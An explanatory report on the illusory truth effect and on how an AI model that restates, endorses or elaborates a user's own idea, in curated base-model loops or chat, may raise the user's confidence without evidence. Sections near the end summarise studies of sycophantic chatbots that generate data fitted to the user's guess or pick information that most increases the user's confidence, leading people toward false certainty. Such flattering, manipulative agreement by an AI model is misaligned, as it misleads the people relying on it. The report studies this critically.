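# The illusory truth effect when an AI model keeps restating a user's own ideas

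## What is the illusory truth effect, and what is a curated loop?

The illusory truth effect is the tendency for a statement to seem truer to people who have encountered it before. Someone who reads an unfamiliar piece of trivia twice, a week apart, tends to rate it as more likely to be true than a similar new statement, even if they have learned nothing in between that supports it. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1970s and use it to help explain why advertising and propaganda work.

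Large language models create a setting that those psychologists did not have in mind. A person types a half-formed idea, and the model restates it in other words. This can happen many times in a long session. Repetition makes people surer of an idea in the laboratory, but it is not obvious whether it does so here, because the two situations differ in several ways.

### The standard experiment

Research on the effect began with Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. Participants came to three sessions, two weeks apart, and at each one marked how sure they were of the truth or falsity of 60 statements. These dealt with politics, sports, the arts and other subjects. All of them sounded plausible, but few college students were likely to know the answers. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber,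 2021) gives examples from the study, including "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", which is true, and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials", which is false because the capybara is a rodent. Some statements appeared in every session and others did not.

Ratings rose for the statements that were repeated and stayed flat for the rest. The flat ratings rule out the possibility that participants simply became more trusting, or more generous with the scale, over the weeks. The rise occurred for both true and false statements, so it is hard to attribute to participants learning the facts between sessions.

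Later researchers mostly use a two-part version of the experiment, and Hassan and Barber ran a typical one. In the exposure phase, participants saw 50 trivia statements, such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days". Each appeared alone on a screen for four seconds, and participants then rated how interesting it was. An exposure is one occasion of reading or hearing a statement. Hassan and Barber wanted to know what extra repetitions add, so they showed some statements once and others as many as nine times. In the test phase a week later, the same people saw the 50 old statements and 50 new ones in random order and rated how truthful each was from 1 to 6. They were told not to look anything up.

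The size of the effect is the average rating of the old statements minus the average rating of the new ones. To ensure that the old statements weren't more believable to begin with, Hassan and Barber rotated the statements so that those that were old for one participant were new for another. Old statements averaged 4.49 and new ones 3.76. Both averages are on the "true" half of the scale, so the typical participant already leaned towards true and repetition made them lean a little further, which is a smaller change than the word "illusory" may suggest.

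Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) catalogued 181 studies in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* and found that most used even simpler designs. Three quarters used trivia statements. In 85 percent, participants encountered each statement only once before the test, and most studies ran both phases in a single session. About a fifth also asked for truth ratings during the exposure phase, as Hasher and colleagues had. Henderson and colleagues point out that this may encourage people to stay consistent with their first answer, which is one reason to ask about interest instead.

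Henderson and colleagues also found that 82 percent of the studies repeated statements word for word, while only 4 percent paraphrased them. They see this as a gap in the research, because people outside the laboratory rarely meet a claim in exactly the same words twice.

### Base models and curated loops

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build the models behind AI assistants. In the first phase, called pre-training, developers train a model to predict what comes next in a document, such as a book, a news article, a piece of computer code or a web forum thread. A model that has gone through only this phase is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, whether that is the opening of a ghost story or half a shopping list.

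A continuation is the passage that a model generates to follow a given text. The model assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next; the software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *First Cloth* (2026) is a short record of such a session from June 2026. A person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and a base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 continued the sentence. The most likely next word was "working", with a probability of about 15 percent, and that branch continued "together producing beautiful weavings". The remaining probability was spread over other words, so a second draw from the same opening could easily have produced a different continuation. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, treat generative models as "multiverse generators" because one beginning has many possible sequels.

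A curated loop is a session in which a person repeatedly chooses among a model's continuations and feeds the choice back as input. The person writes an opening, and the model generates several continuations. The person keeps one that looks promising, perhaps after changing a word or two, and discards the others. The model then generates the next batch from the opening and the chosen passage together.

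*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as janus, includes a detailed first-hand account of this way of working. It proposes that safety researchers use base models to extend their own thinking, with a human doing all of the steering, instead of handing research over to autonomous AI systems. In an appendix, janus describes months of intensive work with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. At each step, janus generated a batch of continuations, most often a handful but sometimes a hundred or more, picked one, and usually branched again within a paragraph. To make this easier, janus built Loom, a program that stores the continuations as branches of a tree. The largest tree was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300 pages.

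Janus mostly contributed by choosing among continuations, and the typed additions were often just half a sentence or a single word. Choosing can be enough to steer a text. With five continuations at each of ten steps, there are 5 to the power of 10 possible sequences of choices, nearly ten million, and the person settles on one. The finished text may therefore follow the person's interests closely even if the person wrote hardly any of it.

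The appendix describes an episode close to this report's subject. janus badly wanted a better interface for exploring branches. A character in one of the generated stories mentioned a "Loom Space", janus steered another character into asking about it, and a later branch contained an operating manual for a device like the one janus wanted. "It put into words what had been crouching in my mind," janus writes, and attributes the match to all the selections made along the way. This is one enthusiast's recollection, and janus was not testing whether the text had changed any belief. Still, an idea janus already half had came back in a text that read like someone else's work.

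An ordinary chat with an assistant is set up differently. After pre-training, the model goes through further phases, together known as post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that the model learns in these phases to play one particular character, a helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant". In a conversation, according to Marks and colleagues, the software puts the user's request into a dialogue with labelled turns, and the model generates the Assistant's next turn. The reply is still a continuation, but of a text in which somebody has just asked the Assistant for something. The user usually sees a single reply and responds to it, and each party's words stay under their own label.

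The practice janus describes in *Cyborgism* has no such border. The text may be a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual, and janus "braids" words into it wherever they seem useful. Some tools, including the one behind *First Cloth*, record who or what produced each branch, but the running text reads as one document. Someone can also run a curated loop with a chat assistant instead of a base model, by asking for four versions of a paragraph, keeping the best and pasting it back with a request for more.

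### One idea in three wordings

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. Someone suspects that street lighting is behind a town's falling bee numbers. In a curated loop, this person starts a document with the sentence "Perhaps the street lights are the reason the town is losing its bees," and over the next few minutes reads continuations that include these:

- "It may be that the lamps are what is driving the bee count down."
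- "Could the town's bees be vanishing because of the lighting along its roads?"
- "There was one line in the beekeeper's notebook: fewer bees again, and I suspect the lamps."

Each is a restatement, a passage that repeats an idea already expressed, in the same or other words, without new evidence. The notebook is a new detail, but it adds no information about bees or lamps. All three also keep the user's caution, with "may", "could" and "suspect". This is worth checking in a real session, because "The lamps are killing the bees" would be a stronger claim than the one the user typed, and a reader who became more confident after reading it might be responding to the firmer tone.

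A model's reply can contain endorsement and elaboration as well as restatement. Suppose the same person shares the idea with a chat assistant, which replies, "You are probably right that the lighting is to blame. Bees that nest near lamps rest less at night and collect less food the next day." The words "that the lighting is to blame" restate the idea. "You are probably right" is an endorsement, a signal that the speaker agrees with the idea. The sentence about rest and food is elaboration, which adds new reasons, details or implications to the idea.

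A reply can endorse, elaborate on and restate a user's idea in a couple of lines, but these give the user very different grounds for confidence. An endorsement is some reason to believe an idea if the speaker knows the subject and would have objected to a bad one, but very little reason if the speaker would have agreed with anything. An elaboration is a reason if it is true. Users have to be careful here, because a language model can generate a plausible mechanism for a false idea as well as for a true one, and janus writes of deliberately exploiting the model's tendency to make things up. A person who grows more confident after reading about tired bees may be reasoning sensibly from an invented fact. Restatement gives no grounds for confidence, so if the user's confidence rises after that alone, something other than evidence has raised it.

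Only restatement is repetition in the sense of the laboratory studies. When participants see the sentence about lithium again, nobody vouches for it or adds an argument. A rise in confidence after the mixed reply above would be weak evidence of the illusory truth effect, because the agreement or the new mechanism could have produced it. To isolate the effect, a researcher would need replies that only restate the idea, and a comparison with people who did not read them. Even the notebook line might confound such a study, because some readers would take it as a sign that the beekeeper agrees.

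### How the loop departs from the experiment

A session made up of pure restatements would still differ from the standard experiment in three ways.

In a curated loop, the idea is the user's own, whereas laboratory participants read statements that a researcher picked for being obscure and have no stake in them. The person with the theory about street lights thought of it, presumably for some reason, and may already have told the neighbours. This also makes the exposures harder to count. In the experiment, the first exposure occurs when the statement appears on the screen. The user in the loop has already thought about the idea and typed it out before the model generates anything. The user then chooses which continuations to keep, so the later exposures are partly the user's doing.

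Hassan and Barber's participants saw an identical sentence up to nine times, but in a curated loop the wording changes. In the bee example, "street lights" become "lamps" and then "the lighting along its roads", while a statement becomes a question and then an entry in a notebook. The user could read the idea a dozen times without seeing the same sentence twice, so any familiarity in the twelfth version would have to come mostly from its meaning.

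The repeated idea also seems to come from someone else. In an experiment like Hassan and Barber's, the statements on the screen have no speaker. In a chat, the Assistant appears to be talking, and in a curated document the speaker may be a narrator, a forum commenter or a beekeeper. The model generated the beekeeper's notebook from a text in which the user had already blamed the lights, so the notebook is not independent support for the idea. But the line does not look like the user's own, and a reader who took it for a second opinion would be counting the user's opinion twice.

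## Why does a repeated statement seem truer?

Psychologists have several explanations for the illusory truth effect, and most of them could be correct at once. They differ mainly on what persists from one exposure to the next: the wording, the meaning, a set of associations in memory, or a vague sense of having come across the idea before. They therefore lead to different predictions about someone who keeps rereading their own theory about street lights and bees in new wording.

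### Ease as a sign of truth

The most common explanation is based on processing fluency, which is how easy or difficult a mental task feels. As Hassan and Barber summarise it, reading a statement once makes it easier to process the next time. The reader notices the ease but does not trace it to the earlier reading. Because the reader has learned from experience that easily processed information tends to be true, they rate the statement as truer.

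The lesson from experience is fairly sensible. Every accurate source gives the same figure for a giraffe's gestation period, while a wrong figure could be any number. Over a lifetime, people probably see the right figure more often than any particular wrong one.

If statements seem truer because they are easier to process, repetition should be only one way to produce the effect. Reber and Schwarz found in 1999 that people rate statements as truer when the colour of the text makes them easier to read, and Lev-Ari and Keysar found something similar for speech that is easy to understand. But Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach note in *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* (2021) that such effects are typically smaller than the effect of repetition, so ease is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

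Repetition also makes a statement easier to process in more than one way. Perceptual fluency is the ease of reading or hearing the words, and colour contrast affects only this. Conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping the meaning, whatever the wording. Someone who has read "the street lights are the reason the town is losing its bees" gains little perceptual fluency for "the lamps are what is driving the bee count down", because the sentences share few words, but should still find the second sentence easy to understand. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Reber (2017) found that paraphrases of earlier statements also get higher truth ratings, so perceptual fluency cannot be essential.

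People seem to interpret the feeling of ease differently depending on the situation. Unkelbach and Stahl argue in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* (2009) that repetition increases fluency automatically, but that people can change how they interpret it. In one of their experiments, participants did so when ease was no longer a good guide to truth. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* describes experiments in which repetition raised judgements of both truth and fakeness. When the researchers left the context of the judgement unspecified, though, repetition made statements seem less false, so people may usually interpret the feeling as a sign of truth.

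*Illusory implications* describes an older proposal that doesn't rely on feelings of ease. The psychologist Gilbert suggested that people at first believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. The first exposure would then be enough to create the belief, even if the reader had good reason to withhold judgement. This is hard to reconcile with the results on fakeness, because people who believed whatever they had read should not find it more fake the second time.

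### What response times reveal

Researchers cannot observe fluency directly, but it should affect how quickly people answer. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) analysed response times with a diffusion model, a common mathematical description of quick decisions between two options.

The model represents a judgement as a running total of evidence. The total moves with a lot of random variation, and the person answers when it reaches one of two limits, here "true" and "false". The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards a limit. The starting point represents bias, because a person whose total starts closer to "true" needs less evidence to give that answer. Nondecision time is the time taken by everything else, such as reading the words and pressing a key.

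Researchers can estimate reading speed and a bias towards "true" separately because they affect response times differently. Faster reading shortens all response times by about the same amount. A bias towards "true" makes "true" answers more common and faster, and "false" answers slower.

In the first experiment, 75 people judged repeated and new statements, some after ten minutes and others after a week. Repetition shortened nondecision time, which suggests easier reading. It also shifted the starting point towards "true" and increased the drift rate, so evidence for the statement accumulated faster. Stump and colleagues take this as a sign that both perceptual and conceptual fluency contribute to the effect. The changes were smaller after a week.

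The second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading from judging. Participants read a question, then saw a one-word answer and judged whether it was correct. They read repeated questions faster. When the researchers modelled only the time from the answer appearing to the response, they still found the bias towards "true", but repetition no longer affected the drift rate. Repetition did affect the drift rate when they modelled the whole trial, including the time spent reading the question. People may therefore begin to weigh a claim before they have finished reading it.

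The experiments are small, and the estimates depend on the diffusion model describing well how people judge trivia. Still, they make it less likely that a single process produces the whole effect. When the wording changes, the part that comes from faster reading should largely disappear, but the lean towards "true" may remain.

### Links between the parts of a statement

*A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect* (Unkelbach and Rom, 2017) bases its explanation on what a statement refers to. "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" refers to capybaras, to size and to marsupials. Most readers have memories of each, but few have memories that connect them. Reading the sentence activates these memories together and strengthens the links between them. When the sentence appears again, its parts already fit together, and the reader takes the fit as a sign of truth. The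 links also make the sentence easier to process, so fluency remains part of the explanation.

Unkelbach and Rom tested the theory in five experiments. The first three showed that a repeated statement seems truer when it has more references in memory and those references fit together better. In the fourth, participants gave higher truth ratings even to new statements that shared references with statements they had already seen. The fifth set up conditions in which, according to the theory, repetition should have no effect.

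The fourth experiment is the most relevant to a curated loop. It suggests that a sentence can seem truer because of earlier sentences about the same things, even if the sentence itself is new. A user who has read a page of continuations about lamps and bees may find the next one convincing partly for this reason.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* cites an argument by Udry and Barber that the repeated statement must keep the original's meaning as well as its references. "The capybara is the smallest of the marsupials" has the same parts as the original but relates them differently, so earlier exposure to the original should not make it seem truer. A continuation in which the street lights attract bees to the town would be a similar case.

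### Familiarity without a source

People can find a claim familiar after they have forgotten where they came across it. In experiments that a group of researchers published in 1979 under the pen name Bacon, participants rated statements as truer when they believed they had seen them before, even if the statements were new. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for deciding where a remembered idea came from. When it fails, the claim may still feel familiar, and the person may have no reason to distrust that feeling.

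Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) devised a way to separate these two influences. As Mattavelli and colleagues describe it, the researchers paired some statements with a credible source, whose statements were true, and others with one that was not credible, whose statements were false. Participants who remembered a statement's source could use it to answer correctly. Those who didn't had to rely on how familiar the statement felt.

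Let R be the probability that a participant recollects the source. Let F be the probability that a participant who fails to recollect it calls the statement true because it feels familiar. A participant can call a statement from the credible source true in either way:

P("true", credible source) = R + (1 − R) × F

Someone who recollects the other source will answer "false", so only familiarity can produce the answer "true":

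P("true", source not credible) = (1 − R) × F

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R. Dividing the second probability by (1 − R) then gives F.

As an invented example, suppose participants call 76 percent of the credible source's statements true, 36 percent of the other source's, and 45 percent of entirely new statements. R is 0.76 − 0.36 = 0.40, and F is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. F is well above 45 percent, so familiarity is making participants more likely to call the other source's statements true. But their memory of the source more than offsets this, and they call those statements true less often than new ones. A researcher who compared only the 36 and 45 percent figures might therefore conclude that repetition had done no harm.

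Suppose that some weeks pass and R drops to 0.10 while F stays the same. Participants will call 0.90 × 0.60 = 54 percent of the discredited statements true, which is more than for new statements. The percentage rises because participants have forgotten who made the claims, even though they have learned nothing new in favour of them.

In practice F would fall too. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that the feeling of familiarity should fade with time, so the outcome depends on whether familiarity or memory of the source fades faster. The equations also assume that anyone who remembers the source answers accordingly, and that a statement is no more familiar to people who have forgotten its source than to people who remember it.

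*Reading is believing* reports results consistent with this explanation. Undergraduates read statements from one reliable and one unreliable source, and statements they had read several times seemed more valid whichever source they came from. This happened even when the students had little memory of the statements or their source.

### Repetition as evidence

The explanations so far involve feelings and memories that the reader may not notice, but people may also knowingly treat repetition as a sign of truth. Mattavelli and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 468 people. In the first, some participants skipped the exposure phase and were told only whether other participants had supposedly seen each statement before. They rated the supposedly repeated statements as truer, although the effect was smaller than for people who had read the statements twice. Mattavelli and colleagues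 note that some may have answered as they thought the researchers wanted, because the instructions asked them to respond as if they had taken part in the exposure phase.

Treating repetition as evidence can be reasonable. Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024), in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, present a formal model in which doing so improves the accuracy of a person's beliefs. A source makes m statements, drawing them from z possible true statements and w possible false ones. Its credibility, α, is how many times more likely it is to draw a particular true statement than a particular false one, so the chance that any one draw is true is zα / (zα + w). The listener has heard a given statement n times and has an initial sense of how plausible it is, γ.

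If the pools of possible statements are large, each hearing multiplies the odds that a statement is true by roughly α, so n hearings multiply them by α to the power of n. Suppose a source has an α of 1.5 and the listener starts out thinking a statement is as likely to be true as false. One hearing raises the probability to 60 percent, a second to 69 percent and a third to 77 percent. The gains shrink with each repetition, as they do in experiments. A statement that the source never makes becomes slightly less likely to be true, because a credible source had many chances to make it.

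The argument only works if the source is credible but sometimes makes errors. If the source were never wrong, hearing a statement once would settle whether it was true, and repetition would add nothing. When the source is occasionally wrong, hearing a statement a second time makes it less likely that the statement was a mistake. If the source mostly tells falsehoods, α is below 1 and each repetition should lower belief.

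Orchinik and colleagues tested whether the effect of repeating a headline depends on the quality of the headlines around it. Nearly 5,000 people said in three rounds whether they would like, comment on or share a set of 16 news headlines, of which 12 were true for one group and 4 for the other. Both groups saw three true and three false headlines that would appear again later, so only the surrounding headlines differed in quality. Participants then rated how much they believed old and new headlines on a 100-point scale. Repetition raised belief by 2 points, and the quality of the surrounding headlines changed that effect by 1.5 points. According to the abstract of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, most people in the low-quality group showed no illusory truth effect, and some appeared to believe headlines less when they were repeated. In another experiment, 2,484 people judged statements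 by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and trust in the source was the best predictor of the effect.

These results count against the idea that people can't resist repetition. Fluency could still explain the effect, since people could be using ease of processing as a cue but giving it less weight in a feed full of falsehoods. The rational account mostly explains why such a cue would be useful. The paper proposing it also cautions that repetition in the laboratory may differ from repetition elsewhere.

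### When the evidence is a copy

In this model, the source chooses afresh what to say each time, so hearing a statement again is informative because the source could have said something else. A restatement in a curated loop isn't informative in this way. The AI restates the theory about street lights because the user typed it, and would do so whether the theory was true or false.

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose the user starts at even odds and reads five restatements, wrongly counting each as mild evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5 to the power of 5, about 7.6 to 1, and the user is now 88 percent sure. But the model would have generated the same restatements from the same opening if the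 user's claim were false and a pesticide were killing the bees. The correct likelihood ratio for each restatement is therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, so the user should have stayed at 50 percent.

Choosing among continuations weakens the evidence even if the model knows something about bees. Suppose each continuation has a 60 percent chance of favouring the theory if the theory is true, and a 40 percent chance if it is false. A single unselected continuation that favours the theory then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But if the user generates five and keeps a favourable one, the evidence is only that at least one of the five was favourable. The probability of that is 99 percent if the theory is true and 92 percent if it is false, a ratio of about 1.07. Five such rounds would justify raising confidence in the theory from 50 percent to about 59 percent. The discarded continuations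 contain most of the information, and a user who forgets them will overestimate how strongly the chosen ones support the theory.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) derive a related result about chatbots that agree too readily. In their example, a person is trying to find the rule behind a sequence of numbers. The person sees 2-4-6, guesses that the numbers go up by two and tells the chatbot, which offers 8-10-12. The chatbot generated the new sequence to fit the guess, but a person who thinks it came from the real rule will take it as confirmation.

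In the derivation, a person starts with some data, d₀, and holds various hypotheses with probabilities p(h|d₀). The person picks one, h*, with those same probabilities and shares it. An unbiased chatbot would supply new data generated by the real process, and over many rounds the person would approach the truth. The agreeable chatbot supplies data generated from h*, and the person applies Bayes' rule as if the data were independent. Averaged over all the hypotheses the person might have shared and all the data the chatbot might have returned, the person's updated probabilities are p(h|d₀) again, so on average the person learns nothing.

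Individuals become more confident even though the group's average belief stays the same. Imagine a hundred people who consider street lights and a pesticide equally likely causes of the bee decline. Fifty of them mention the lights to a chatbot and fifty mention the pesticide, and each ends up 88 percent sure of the cause they mentioned. The group's average belief in street lights is still 50 percent, but almost everyone is more certain than they should be. Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to people who have no wish to be right and no tendency to seek agreement, as long as they are mistaken about how the chatbot produces its data.

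*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) makes a similar point with a chatbot that always selects the information that will most increase the user's confidence in what she just said. The user reasons perfectly except that she believes the chatbot is impartial. She can become almost certain of something false, even though the chatbot's rule does not favour false claims over true ones.

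In both analyses the chatbot supplies new information, so they concern selective evidence more than restatement. A pure restatement would mislead a user only if they made the cruder mistake of treating the repetition as evidence for the claim.

### Predictions for a reworded idea

Suppose the user reads that "the lamps are what is driving the bee count down". If the illusory truth effect came mainly from perceptual fluency, this sentence should have very little effect, because most of its words are new. Conceptual fluency should help more, but the user has been thinking about the idea for some time and may already find it about as easy to grasp as it can be, whereas the capybara sentence had much more room to become easier.

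Under the referential theory, restating an idea should have less effect the more developed the idea already is. Someone who thought of the street lights a minute ago has few links in memory between lamps and bees, and a restatement could strengthen them. After a year of arguing the point with neighbours, the same person would have many more links, so a restatement should add less. Varied wording might work better than exact repetition, since mentioning the lamps, the roads and the beekeeper's notebook would connect the idea to more things in memory.

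The familiarity account implies that the risk grows after the session. During the session, the user can probably remember where the idea came from. A month later, the user may only recall reading somewhere that street lights harm bees. The equations from Begg and colleagues do not carry over directly, because users who remember that an idea was their own cannot tell from this whether it is false. They can only conclude that the restatement should not count as a second opinion.

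On the rational account, how a restatement affects a user's confidence depends on where the user thinks the text comes from. A user who regards the model as a knowledgeable source that sometimes makes mistakes will gain confidence with each restatement, while one who understands that the model is reworking the prompt should gain none.

Labelling every restatement, for example with "generated from your own sentence", would help to tell these explanations apart. If the rational account is right, users who believe the label should stop becoming more confident. If fluency is responsible, the label might reduce the effect, because people can discount a feeling of ease when its cause is obvious, but the statement would still feel easy to process. If people find the statement familiar but forget where it came from, the label would work only while they remembered it, so a researcher would need to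 test them again some weeks later.

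## How large is the effect, and does knowing better protect against it?

On average, repetition raises a statement's truth rating by a little over a third of a standard deviation. This estimate comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, in which Steeven Ye and colleagues combined 366 measurements of the effect from 182 studies. The studies appeared between 1977 and 2025 and had 31,184 participants in total.

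To combine results from different rating scales, researchers convert them into a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, a difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations:

d = (average for repeated statements − average for new statements) / standard deviation

The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small adjustment for studies with few participants. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, participants' average ratings of new statements had a standard deviation of 0.67 points, so a g of 0.37 would be about a quarter of a point on the experiment's six-point scale.

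The estimate was considerably higher before correction. Ye, Attali and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information to Systematic review and meta-Analysis*, give an uncorrected average of 0.57, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.64. The corrected interval runs from 0.30 to 0.44. The correction deals with small-study effects. Results from small studies vary a lot by chance, and those that happen to show a large effect are more likely to reach a journal, so a simple average of published results tends to be too high. Ye and colleagues used a method called PEESE, which fits a line to the results:

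g = b₀ + b₁ × v

Here v is the sampling variance of a result, which is larger for smaller studies. If small studies find bigger effects, b₁ is positive. The corrected estimate is b₀, the effect the line predicts for an imaginary study so large that v is zero.

The first draft of the meta-analysis had no such correction. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer warned that its estimate was probably inflated and recommended PEESE. One weakness of PEESE is that small studies might find larger effects for a good reason, such as closer supervision of participants. Many papers also omit figures needed for the calculation. Depending on how Ye and colleagues filled these gaps and which formula they used, the uncorrected average ranged from 0.46 to 0.75.

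The effect also varies widely between studies. The figures in the supplement imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across comparisons. If the effects follow a bell curve around the uncorrected average, repetition would either not change truth ratings or lower them in roughly one comparison in eight. Some of this variation comes from cues about whether a statement is true. Without any cue, the corrected effect was 0.43. With a cue that the statement was false, it was −0.18, according to the *Peer Review File*, so participants rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. The effect also depended on the type of statement, the task participants did when they first read it, and how long they had to read it.

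In an earlier meta-analysis, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated the difference between repeated and new statements at about half a standard deviation. This is close to the uncorrected average of 0.57, so today's lower figure is probably due more to the correction than to weaker results in recent studies.

Dechêne and colleagues also measured how much the rating of the same statement rose from one session to the next, and found an average rise of 0.39. The rise was about 0.25 when both sessions took place on the same day, although the difference from longer delays could be due to chance. This measure is closer to what happens in a curated loop, where someone can grow surer of one idea over an afternoon with no set of new statements for comparison. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* adds that the effect is larger when people judge a mixture of repeated and new claims than when they judge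 only repeated ones. Much of the text in a curated loop may concern a single idea, so the usual estimate could be too high for such a loop.

### What more repetitions add

In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, described earlier, 51 participants saw statements up to nine times. The second experiment used the same one-week delay and six-point scale, but its 57 participants, aged 21 to 35, saw statements up to 27 times.

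| Exposures before the test | First experiment | Fitted curve | Second experiment | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 4.26 | 4.07 |
| 3 | 4.51 | 4.37 | – | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | 4.51 | – | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | 4.61 | – | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.78 | 4.60 |
| 18 | – | – | 4.72 | 4.82 |
| 27 | – | – | 4.87 | 4.95 |

The fitted values come from the logarithmic curves that lie closest to the averages. With n for the number of exposures before the test and ln for the natural logarithm, they are:

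First experiment: rating = 3.89 + 0.34 × ln(n + 1)

Second experiment: rating = 3.84 + 0.33 × ln(n + 1)

The formulas use n + 1 because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Each doubling of n + 1, whether from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20, adds a little under a quarter of a point, so each further gain of the same size takes more repetitions than the last.

To test the shape of the effect, Hassan and Barber calculated how closely each participant's ratings correlated with the number of exposures and with its logarithm. The average correlation was higher for the logarithm in both experiments, at 0.52 against 0.46 in the first and 0.56 against 0.47 in the second.

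Even so, the logarithmic curve is not steep enough at the start. It predicts a rise of under a quarter of a point from the first exposure, but ratings rose by 0.51 in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second. That was about half of the total rise, which was measured over nine exposures in the first experiment and 27 in the second. Participants who saw a statement once in the exposure phase read it a second time when they rated it, so this half of the increase came with the second reading. Between nine and 27 exposures, ratings rose by only 0.09, and Hassan and Barber found no statistically significant differences beyond nine.

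A user who has thought about an idea, typed it and reread it may already have had the exposures that raise belief the most. In the first experiment, going from three exposures to nine added just 0.18 points. Participants also read trivia for about an hour, and Hassan and Barber suspect that boredom may have enlarged the effect, since people who think harder about a statement seem less susceptible. Someone choosing among continuations of their own theory is presumably paying more attention.

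Frequent repetition can also make people suspicious. Hassan and Barber describe a 2013 experiment by Koch and Zerback, whose participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system. The claim that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations appeared one, three, five or seven times. In Koch and Zerback's statistical model of the answers, repetition made the claim more believable, but it also led readers to regard the interview as an attempt to persuade them. They then trusted the speaker less and rated the claim as less true.

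Truth ratings did not show a similar backlash in Hassan and Barber's experiments, perhaps because a list of trivia doesn't come from someone trying to persuade the reader. A chat assistant that made the same point seven times in one reply might well provoke one. But in a curated loop, the user asked for the continuations and chose which to keep, so they have less reason to suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them.

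### How long the effect lasts

For *The Trajectory of Truth*, 567 British adults sorted 64 obscure statements by topic. They then rated statements for truth in four tests, held immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Each test mixed 16 of the old statements with 16 new ones, and no statement appeared in more than one test. On a scale from 1 to 7, the old statements scored 0.68 points higher than the new ones in the immediate test, 0.39 higher after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. Ratings of the new statements hardly changed, so the gap shrank because ratings of the old ones fell.

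Dechêne and colleagues found no link between the delay and the size of the effect, but they were mostly comparing separate studies that used different tasks. The few experiments that varied the delay produced conflicting results. Nadarevic and Erdfelder found no effect after ten minutes and a moderate one after a week, while Silva and colleagues found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. *The Trajectory of Truth* is stronger evidence because the same people took all four tests and the sample was large.

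This result counts against the idea that repeated claims become more convincing as people forget where they read them. But the statements in this experiment came from no particular source, so participants could not have forgotten a reason to distrust them. The result may therefore not apply to a user who forgets that an idea was their own.

The size of the effect varies even when the delay is the same. A week after a single exposure, it was 0.27 points on the seven-point scale in *The Trajectory of Truth* and 0.51 points on the six-point scale in Hassan and Barber's first experiment. The two experiments used different tasks and statements, and Hassan and Barber's statements were all true. Hassan and Barber also found a larger effect in older participants, but the effect had almost no overall link with age in the much larger British sample.

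### Does knowledge protect people?

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. This contradicted researchers' long-held assumption that repetition could only influence people who did not know the answer. Under that assumption, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean should reject "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" however often they read it.

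*Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) describes a comparison of two models of how people judge a statement. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory for the answer and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In the fluency-first model, they use their knowledge only if fluency has not settled the judgment.

Let k be the probability that someone knows the answer, f the probability that fluency leads them to say "true", and t the probability that they say "true" when they have to guess. For a false statement, the models can be written as:

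Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − k) × [f + (1 − f) × t]

Fluency first: P("true") = f + (1 − f) × (1 − k) × t

In an invented example, 90 percent of people know that a statement is false, and the rest guess "true" half the time. For simplicity, f is zero when the statement is new and 0.2 when it is repeated. Under both models, people would call the new statement true 5 percent of the time. Repetition would raise this to 6 percent if knowledge comes first, but to 24 percent if fluency does.

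The fluency-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data well, unlike the knowledge-first model. Knowledge still helps when fluency comes first. In the example, people reject the repeated falsehood 76 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if none of them knew the answer.

The two models can be hard to tell apart because researchers may misjudge what participants know. If only 60 percent of people knew the answer, the knowledge-first model would predict a rise from 20 to 24 percent. An effect for a supposedly well-known fact therefore doesn't rule out that model, and researchers have to compare how well each model fits the whole pattern of answers. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has since reopened the question of whether fluency dominates. The order may also differ between people. Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017), in *Competing cues*, found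 that older adults relied on their knowledge when a fluent statement contradicted it.

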